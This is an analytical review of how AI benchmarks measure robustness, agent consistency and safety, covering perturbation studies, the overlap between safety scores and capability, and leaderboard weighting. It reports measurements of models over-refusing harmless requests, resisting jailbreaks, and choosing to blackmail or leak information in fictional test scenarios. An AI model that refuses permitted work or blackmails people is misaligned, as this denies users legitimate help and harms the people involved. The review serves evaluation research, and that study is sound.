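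Some models with similar accuracy differed widely in robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy came with a 40-point difference in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat such cases as exceptions to a strong trend.

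They also cite ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where robustness and performance correlate at 0.91 at the dataset level. The scores they list for 14 models on two of its datasets give a correlation across models of 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where most models score between 80% and 92%, and −0.11 on FinQA, a set of financial questions where no model scores above 47%.

The FinQA result depends on how ToRR defines robustness. The less a model's score varies between versions of a question, the more robust it is, so a model that always gets a question wrong is perfectly robust on it. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest FinQA accuracy (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). Without that model, the correlation is 0.61.

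The type of change hardly affected average accuracy in the 24-configuration experiment. No single factor, such as the noise or the number of worked examples, accounted for more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores on any dataset. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that the changes are largely interchangeable sources of noise. The averages don't establish this, because a change that breaks as many answers as it fixes doesn't change the average. The experiment also covered only mild, meaning-preserving changes, not strong attacks or tool use.

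### How a formula can separate consistency from accuracy

Results for agents depend just as much on definitions. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's pass rate. A task scores 0.36 if the agent passes it 80% of the time, 0 if the agent passes it half the time, and 1 if the agent always fails it.

Suppose each agent's success rate is the same on every task, so that accuracy determines consistency. If the agents' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is zero, because consistency falls until the success rate reaches 50% and then rises again. If the rates are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the correlation is 0.97. A factor analysis would therefore treat consistency as a separate dimension in the first group of agents and merge it with accuracy in the second, even though the same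 formula links them in both groups.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so agents with equal accuracy can differ in consistency. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with invented results for ten tasks, each attempted four times. The ceiling is the share of tasks solved at least once, and the floor is the share solved every time. The last column uses the formula of Rabanser and colleagues.

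| Results on the ten tasks | Pass rate | Ceiling | Floor | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six always solved, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Three always solved, five sometimes, two never | 60% | 80% | 30% | 0.55 |
| Nine sometimes solved, one never | 60% | 90% | 0% | 0.25 |

These patterns produce the same pass rate, but the difference between them matters in practice. A user can learn to avoid the four tasks that the first agent never solves, but can't rely on the third agent for any task.

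How much consistency can vary depends on the level of accuracy. If $a$ is an agent's average success rate and $V$ is the variance of its success rates across tasks, then

$$\text{consistency} = (2a-1)^2 + 4V$$

Accuracy determines the first term, while the second depends on how the successes are distributed. Consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1 at 60% accuracy, but only from 0.88 to 1 at 97%. Rabanser and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

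*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) extends the idea to different wordings of a question. It defines a question's accessibility as the share of wordings on which the model succeeds. Two models can have the same mean accessibility even if one succeeds on every wording of some questions and the other succeeds on some wordings of every question. The first is more robust if a model has to succeed on all of several wordings, and the second is more robust if one success is enough.

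### What changed as agents became more accurate

Rabanser and colleagues applied their metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times and also tested rewordings, tool faults and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

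They group the metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The table gives the main formulas and the trends among newer models, which are generally more accurate.

| Metric | Calculation | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean of $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$ over tasks | Still low, with no reliable improvement across both benchmarks |
| Robustness to faults and environment changes | $\min(acc_2/acc_1,\ 1)$ | Near the ceiling for most models |
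| Robustness to rewording | $\min(acc_2/acc_1,\ 1)$ | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure | Improvement on τ-bench, but none on GAIA |
| Safety | 1 minus the violation rate times average severity | Fewer violations in the newest models |

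Consistency also covers the steps an agent takes and the computing resources it uses. From run to run, the agents chose similar types of action but in different orders, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs less alike.

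Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare, serious failures. The score rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They conclude that reliability has lagged behind capability.

Part of such a lag can come from the formulas. If average accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the term $(2a-1)^2$ is 0.16 at both levels, so an agent can improve greatly without becoming more consistent by this measure. The predictability score, in contrast, can rise with accuracy alone. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that gives its overall success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although it is no better at telling its successes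 from its failures. An average of these scores therefore doesn't separate reliability from accuracy.

The differences between individual metrics are better evidence of separate dimensions. Calibration and discrimination did not improve together on GAIA, as they should have if both depended strongly on a single dimension. But the study covers only 15 models, and some of the metrics are noisy. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run gets an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0.

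Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. An agent that confidently solves a task will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier review found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, most noticeably in calibration.

### Agents with missing, redundant or wrong information

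In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether more capable models lose less performance when conditions get worse. They altered one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the procedures it must follow, context from earlier interaction, or the descriptions of its tools. For each, they removed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of disturbance.

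Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon requires agents to use various software applications. Each model attempted every task once undisturbed and once with each kind of disturbance, for a total of 300 disturbed attempts per benchmark. The table shows the average scores before and after disturbance, with the relative drop in brackets. The capability index comes from Artificial Analysis and uses the best published score for each model family.

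| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
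| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |

More capable models tended to have smaller relative drops, but the rank correlations calculated from these figures, 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, are not statistically significant. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the two DeepSeek models are only one point apart in capability, and one lost more than ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

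Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The estimate is 0.30, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, more than half of studies this small would fail to find a significant result. The study therefore doesn't show that capability and robustness are unrelated. The near-zero agreement between the benchmarks is just as uncertain, with a plausible range of about −0.6 to 0.7.

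The relative drops are also imprecise, because each undisturbed score comes from a single attempt at 25 tasks. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the 25 undisturbed Toolathlon tasks, and its relative drop was 41%. The drop would have been 56% if it had solved four and 11% if it had solved two. A bad undisturbed run also makes a model look robust. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop on APEX-Agents, but its score after disturbance ranked eighth of the ten models.

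Ten models are enough to disprove the claim that similar capability guarantees similar robustness, provided that two similarly capable models really do differ in robustness. The gap between the two DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents is probably real, since they scored 80.3 and 47.0 over 300 disturbed attempts each. On Toolathlon, however, their relative drops were nearly equal, so any particular weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to concern the kind of work in APEX-Agents more than disturbances in general.

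Xu and colleagues also tested a different kind of robustness from consistency across rewordings. When they removed necessary information, the agent had to detect that it was missing and ask for it, which the original task did not require. They examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility that someone had altered its inputs in any of the 30. Checking doubtful information could well be a separate skill that ordinary benchmarks seldom test.

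Two disturbances to the same source of information, such as the tool descriptions, affected more similar sets of tasks than two disturbances of the same type, such as missing information. The most harmful disturbances differed by benchmark. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did by far the most harm, while on APEX-Agents several changes to procedures and additions of irrelevant material were about equally harmful.

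The study can't separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency because each agent had only one attempt at each version of a task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* gave its agents four attempts, which makes it possible to measure the two separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between the ceiling and the floor grew from 9 points on the baseline tasks to 27 on a harder version. All five models in that analysis became both less capable and less consistent.

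### Easy questions that models must answer every time

If robustness comes with mastery, it should be highest on questions that people find easy and the best models nearly always get right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such prompts in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is given a picture and must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

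The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found similar results on IMDB, with 81% to 94% consistency at similar accuracies. Models with high accuracy are thus fairly consistent, but failing about one in seven groups of easy questions is still a lot for a system that works unsupervised.

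A drop of this kind can occur without a separate reliability dimension. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Requiring repeated success also magnifies small differences in accuracy, so models with accuracies of 96% and 98% would score 85% and 92%. The stricter test could therefore separate the models without measuring anything new. Two models with the same single-try accuracy but clearly different consistency would be better evidence of a separate dimension. With 136 groups of prompts, the sampling error of a score near 86% is about three points, so only fairly large differences would count.

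Kelly and colleagues report that the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. In the 12 models they chose as representative, the at-least-once score was always between 98.5% and 100%. The gap is therefore nearly equal to 100 minus the consistent score, and including both the gap and the consistent score in a score matrix would count one measurement twice.

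Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A low score on this test may therefore simply reflect poor visual perception. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the benchmark over the preceding six months. That fits the prediction that robustness on easy tasks improves as models do, but it doesn't show whether consistency improved more than accuracy alone would imply.

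### Which disturbance does the most harm

Even the ranking of disturbances by how much they harm a model can depend on the metric. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through small language models. They measured output divergence, which is how much the generated text changes, and negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives low probability to the actual next words. The table shows the results for GPT-2, a 2019 model, at a corruption rate of 30%. Its negative log-likelihood on uncorrupted text was 3.92.

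| Corruption | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens (words or word pieces) | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled order | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters change the output most, but random tokens raise the negative log-likelihood most. Synonyms and shuffling also rank in opposite orders on the two metrics. These rankings depend on the corruption rate, too. At 5%, random characters are the most harmful by both metrics. With random characters, negative log-likelihood is lower at 50% corruption than at 30%, while output divergence keeps rising. Perhaps the model assigns random characters a higher probability once they fill the passage, so each new one adds less to the negative log-likelihood.

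GPT-2 and the two small Qwen2.5 models in the study are far weaker than current systems, so the exact order may not carry over. But the disagreement between the metrics could affect which tests a robustness survey includes. A tester who used only output divergence might drop the random-token test as milder than the typo test, while one who used only negative log-likelihood might drop the typo test instead. Their score matrices would then have different robustness columns even if they had tested the same models.

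## Whether safety benchmarks add dimensions of their own

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, avoids stereotypes or repeats common misconceptions. If these benchmarks measure something other than capability, including them in a table of capability scores should add dimensions. Otherwise, a developer could train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety.

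Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and tested which safety benchmarks allow it. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, standardised the scores on each benchmark and extracted the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. They used a model's score on this component as its capabilities score. They then ran the models on each safety benchmark, reversed scales where needed so that higher always meant safer, and computed the rank correlation with the capabilities score. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score.

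| Area | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI (text) | 0.82 |
| Static adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A (images) | 0.98 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Calibration | Calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
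| Dynamic adversarial robustness | Three sets of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | PGD attacks on images | −0.42 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weaponisation risk | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Static tests reuse examples that older models got wrong, while dynamic tests attack the model being tested. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

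Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. They call correlations with the capabilities score low if they are below 0.40, and they compare the high ones with 0.68, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. A closer comparison is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the capabilities score itself, which is about $\sqrt{0.71}$, or 0.84, because the component explains 71% of the variance. The correlations for TruthfulQA and ETHICS are close to 0.84, so these two behave almost like additional capability benchmarks.

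A model gets a high WMDP score by failing to answer questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so more knowledgeable models score lower. WMDP's correlation of −0.88 with capability makes it as redundant as a correlation of 0.88 would. The benchmark may still be useful for tracking a danger that grows with capability, but it hardly adds a new dimension.

### What a high correlation can mean

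A safety benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it is partly a capability test. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about people from different social groups, using some passages that contain the answer and others that leave it open. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits the factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, in which BBQ loaded on reasoning.

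In Ren and colleagues' data, much of the overlap with capability comes from questions whose passages settle the answer. Scores on these questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on questions whose passages leave the answer open correlated at −0.37. The first kind is close to ordinary reading comprehension, so averaging the two mixes a capability test with a test of bias.

The scoring formula can also affect how closely a safety benchmark tracks capability. Across chat models, calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure agents' predictability, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it can improve when accuracy rises even if calibration doesn't.

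The other explanation is that more capable models really are safer in the respect the benchmark measures. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, and users benefit even if the improvement comes only from greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility. They expect a genuine safety property that correlates strongly with capability to improve as models grow, and suggest that safety researchers work on problems that won't improve with scale.

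The correlation is the same under both explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers need to examine what the questions require and check whether the score predicts harm outside the benchmark. As with other metrics, a high correlation doesn't prove the property is inseparable from capability, since developers may improve both at once.

### What a low correlation can mean

A safety score may have a low correlation with capability because it measures a separate property, but random measurement error can also lower the correlation. Suppose only a quarter of the variance in a safety score reflects lasting differences between models. A true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly measured capability would then appear as $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.4$. Small samples add uncertainty. With 26 chat models, the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

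Scores on many safety benchmarks also vary little between models, which leaves little to correlate with other metrics. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial conversations. Item response theory spread these models over a wide range of estimated abilities, but one or two answers can determine a model's position at the top of that range, because a score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means a single unsafe answer.

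Differences in capability and in willingness to cause harm can also cancel out in a safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Suppose a weak agent attempts 60% of the harmful tasks and completes half of those, while a strong agent attempts 30% and completes them all. Both complete 30% and get the same safety score, although the weak agent is twice as willing to cause harm.

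Two safety tests that still correlate after adjustment for capability give better evidence of a separate property. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores and found that AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a dimension for that behaviour, not for safety in general. The estimate is also imprecise, as resampling whole developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

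In the same study, these correlations depended heavily on which models were included. Knowledge scores correlated at −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, but at −0.16 after the researchers added newer and more varied models, for a total of 40. The correlation between knowledge scores and jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Two of the agent benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. Results for image classifiers also depend on the models included. The −0.42 correlation for PGD attacks comes from 63 adversarially trained classifiers, whereas Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and resistance to attacks rose together in their broader collection.

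Other studies find weak links between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose unsafe actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Two newer Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but at most 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. These comparisons remove some of the differences in training policy, but a few pairs can't establish a general rule.

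Safety may span several dimensions, even if it varies separately from capability. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and found that benchmarks for refusal, bias or safety detection often correlated weakly with others in the same group. They don't take this as proof of poor measurement, because a concept such as bias may have many unrelated parts.

Some of the agreement found among safety benchmarks came from how they were scored. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge free-text answers tended to correlate with one another, even when they measured different concepts. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text refusal tests. A cluster of safety benchmarks may therefore reflect a shared scoring method.

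### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions within safety by analyzing models' individual answers. They tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with about 5,000 usable items, and ran their factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly. Two factors explained 69%. Three explained 77% and fit acceptably, with a comparative fit index of 0.97.

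They call the first factor refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with them at −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and benchmarks, which makes this the best supported of the three dimensions.

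The second factor, truthfulness, reflects scores on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The study included no capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether this factor is separate from capability. The correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA and the capabilities score in 2024 suggests it may not be. However, Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to explain by knowledge alone why it belongs to this factor.

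The third factor, contextual harm, rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate with each other at 0.58. The factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as judge, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of automatic scorer, so the three factors group the benchmarks exactly as their scoring methods do.

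Shared scoring can't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction from those on the other refusal tests, since it would tend to make the scores agree. It could well explain the contextual-harm factor. Rescoring all the answers with one judge would show whether that factor remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" dimensions as a firm result. When they fitted models with several abilities directly to the items, two dimensions came out best by one common criterion.

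### Safety and reasoning in the same analysis

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional item response theory to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. Ai2 ran the analysis without labeling the questions as reasoning or safety. It found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis.

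The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. In Ai2's results, safer models have lower values on the safety dimension, so the signs in that column are reversed here.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks and harmless requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
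| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlate with the safety dimension at 0.84 or above, and all six test how models respond to harmful requests or jailbreaks. Scores on BBQ and WMDP hardly depend on it. "Resistance to harmful requests" would therefore be a more exact name for the dimension. Because six of the 16 benchmarks are so similar, a dimension of this kind was almost bound to appear, and Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could have produced other dimensions.

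The results for BBQ and WMDP agree with the 2024 correlations despite different models and methods, so the link between these scores and capability is unlikely to be an accident of one set of models. The evidence on jailbreaks is less consistent. HarmBench correlates positively with reasoning here, but the jailbreak tests that Ren and colleagues built from HarmBench's requests correlated negatively with capability. The attacks and the model populations both differed, and either could explain the difference in results.

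Some benchmarks mix the two dimensions. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts depend mainly on safety, and scores on the 250 harmless ones depend mainly on reasoning. XSTest has about equal numbers of each kind, and its total score falls between the two dimensions. These results fit poorly with the finding that how often a model refuses harmless requests simply reflects how strict it is. The difference may arise because OR-Bench-Hard contains harder borderline requests, which strict models refuse more often, while recognizing that an easier request is harmless takes only good comprehension.

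BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do equally well on every question in a benchmark. This comparison doesn't test the number of dimensions, because a version with a single ability dimension could also beat that baseline by learning which questions are hard. The analysis covers only models released by March 2025, so it can't show whether the two dimensions still describe current systems.

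### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

HarmBench is central to both item-level studies, but its items may not form a single scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit from October 2026, tested this with results for 81 models on 398 items. The audit first considered four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. On three, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

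The items are of three types: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The audit compared models with one to ten unlabelled dimensions and two models whose structure was stated in advance. One of these two had a factor for each type of item, and the other had a factor for each of seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment. The audit scored each model by its log-loss on held-out answers, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The last column converts the loss into a typical value of $p$.

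| Structure | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability; items differ in difficulty | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| The same, and items differ in discrimination | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| The same, with a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Unlabelled dimensions | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| One factor per request type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One factor per subject | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

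The drop in loss from 0.470 with one dimension to 0.287 with two is misleading, because the first figure appears to come from a failed estimation. The model in the second row includes the one in the first row as a special case, so it should fit the training answers at least as well, but its published fit statistics imply that it fits them much worse. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also warns about applying methods designed for human testing to AI data.

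More dimensions gave a smaller but consistent gain over the best one-dimensional model (0.322), with the three-factor structure doing better in all five random splits of the answers. Adding unlabelled dimensions beyond the second hardly helped, so the data are inconsistent with a single dimension but don't show how many are needed.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on what a model has memorised as well as on whether it refuses. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions depend much less on safety than its other questions do. When the auditors removed the copyright questions, adding a second factor still improved prediction, but it reduced the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises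 the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%.

The auditors then checked whether models from different developers perform alike on each item when their ability is equal. If one refusal ability explains the answers, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with equal ability should be equally likely to pass each item. The auditors sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three ability bands and compared pass rates within each band. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference.

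When the auditors matched models on a single overall ability, 13 of the 398 items differed by developer. Only one did when they matched models separately on each type of request, and two did when they matched by subject, both about cybercrime. A plausible explanation is that two models with the same overall score can differ on individual items because they have different strengths, for example one on copyright and the other on direct requests.

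The narrower matching could also hide real differences between developers, because it estimates ability from the same items it tests. For instance, if Anthropic's models did better on most copyright items, their copyright ability would be estimated as higher, and few single items would stand out. Poor estimates of overall ability could also have produced some of the original 13 differences. The same check found no item that behaved differently for closed and open-weight models, although their average pass rates were 78% and 51%. That gap is compatible with one ability scale fitting both groups, with the closed models having higher ability.

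## When summary scores disagree

Leaderboards usually turn a table of scores into a single ranking. If every column puts the models in the same order, any reasonable summary gives that order too. But if the scores also vary along a second dimension, such as refusal strictness alongside reasoning, anyone who ranks the models has to decide how much weight to give each dimension, so two careful testers can pick different winners from the same data.

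### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose that testers score two models under four conditions:

| Model | Plain questions | Reworded | With typos | Long documents | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Model A has the higher mean and median and leads in more conditions, but Model B has the higher worst-condition score. B also does slightly better on jobs that have one step under each condition and require every step to succeed. If errors are independent, A completes $0.9^3 \times 0.5$, or 36%, of such jobs, and B completes $0.78^4$, or 37%.

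Equal weights are also a choice. If long documents get a weight of $w$ and the other conditions share the rest equally, A averages $90 - 40w$, which falls below B's 78 once $w$ exceeds 0.3. So a user who works with long documents a third of the time should prefer B, even though the plain mean favours A.

Robustness metrics can conflict in the same way, as an earlier example showed. The choice of reference models can also change how models rank. Suppose model C's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% under a shift, and model D's falls from 60% to 48%. The table gives effective robustness relative to the reference line from the earlier example, $\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = \text{logit}\,x - 0.6$, and a flatter one, $\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.5\,\text{logit}\,x$.

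| Summary | C | D | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | 70% | 48% | C |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 12 points | D |
| Relative drop | 22.2% | 20.0% | D |
| Effective robustness, first line | −13.2 points | +2.8 points | D |
| Effective robustness, flatter line | −5.0 points | −7.1 points | C |

The last two rows differ only in the reference models, so adding or removing other models can reverse the order of C and D even when their own scores stay the same.

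### Mild and severe shifts

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts among more than 40 image classifiers. They used an image generator to make pictures of objects from 100 ImageNet classes, then gradually strengthened one of 14 shifts, such as snow, fog or a painting style, while keeping the scene much the same. An automatic filter removed most pictures that no longer showed the right object, leaving about 192,000.

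The table shows three of the classifiers, with results averaged over the shifts. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network and DeiT3 is a Transformer. The means cover six severity levels, including no shift.

| Classifier | No shift | Most severe shift | Mean accuracy | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 89% | 4 points |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 87% | 4 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 82% | 86% | 1 point |

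ConvNeXt has the best mean accuracy, while CLIP has the smallest drop and does best under the most severe shift. The two tie at the second most severe step, so a test with a larger share of severely shifted images would favour CLIP, and one with a smaller share would favour ConvNeXt.

The ranking of ConvNeXt and DeiT3 depends on the summary score. ConvNeXt makes fewer errors on the shifted images, but DeiT3's error rises less (0.61 of AlexNet's rise, compared with 0.69 for ConvNeXt). When Dünkel and colleagues corrected for ordinary accuracy, ConvNeXt came out ahead again. The two models are close on every measure, and the choice of summary matters most when models are close.

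Rankings by accuracy drop can also change with severity. The order stayed the same at every severity on the cartoon style, but on the painting style, a standard vision Transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs at low severity and more at high severity. Its average drop doesn't describe its behaviour at either end, so Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each severity. They caution that the generator's own biases, rather than the intended shift, can cause failures.

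### How the weights choose the leader

Sha and Zhao measured how much the weights matter on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible set equally likely. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven.

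The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but a user who needs mathematics could choose from 440 models with higher MATH scores.

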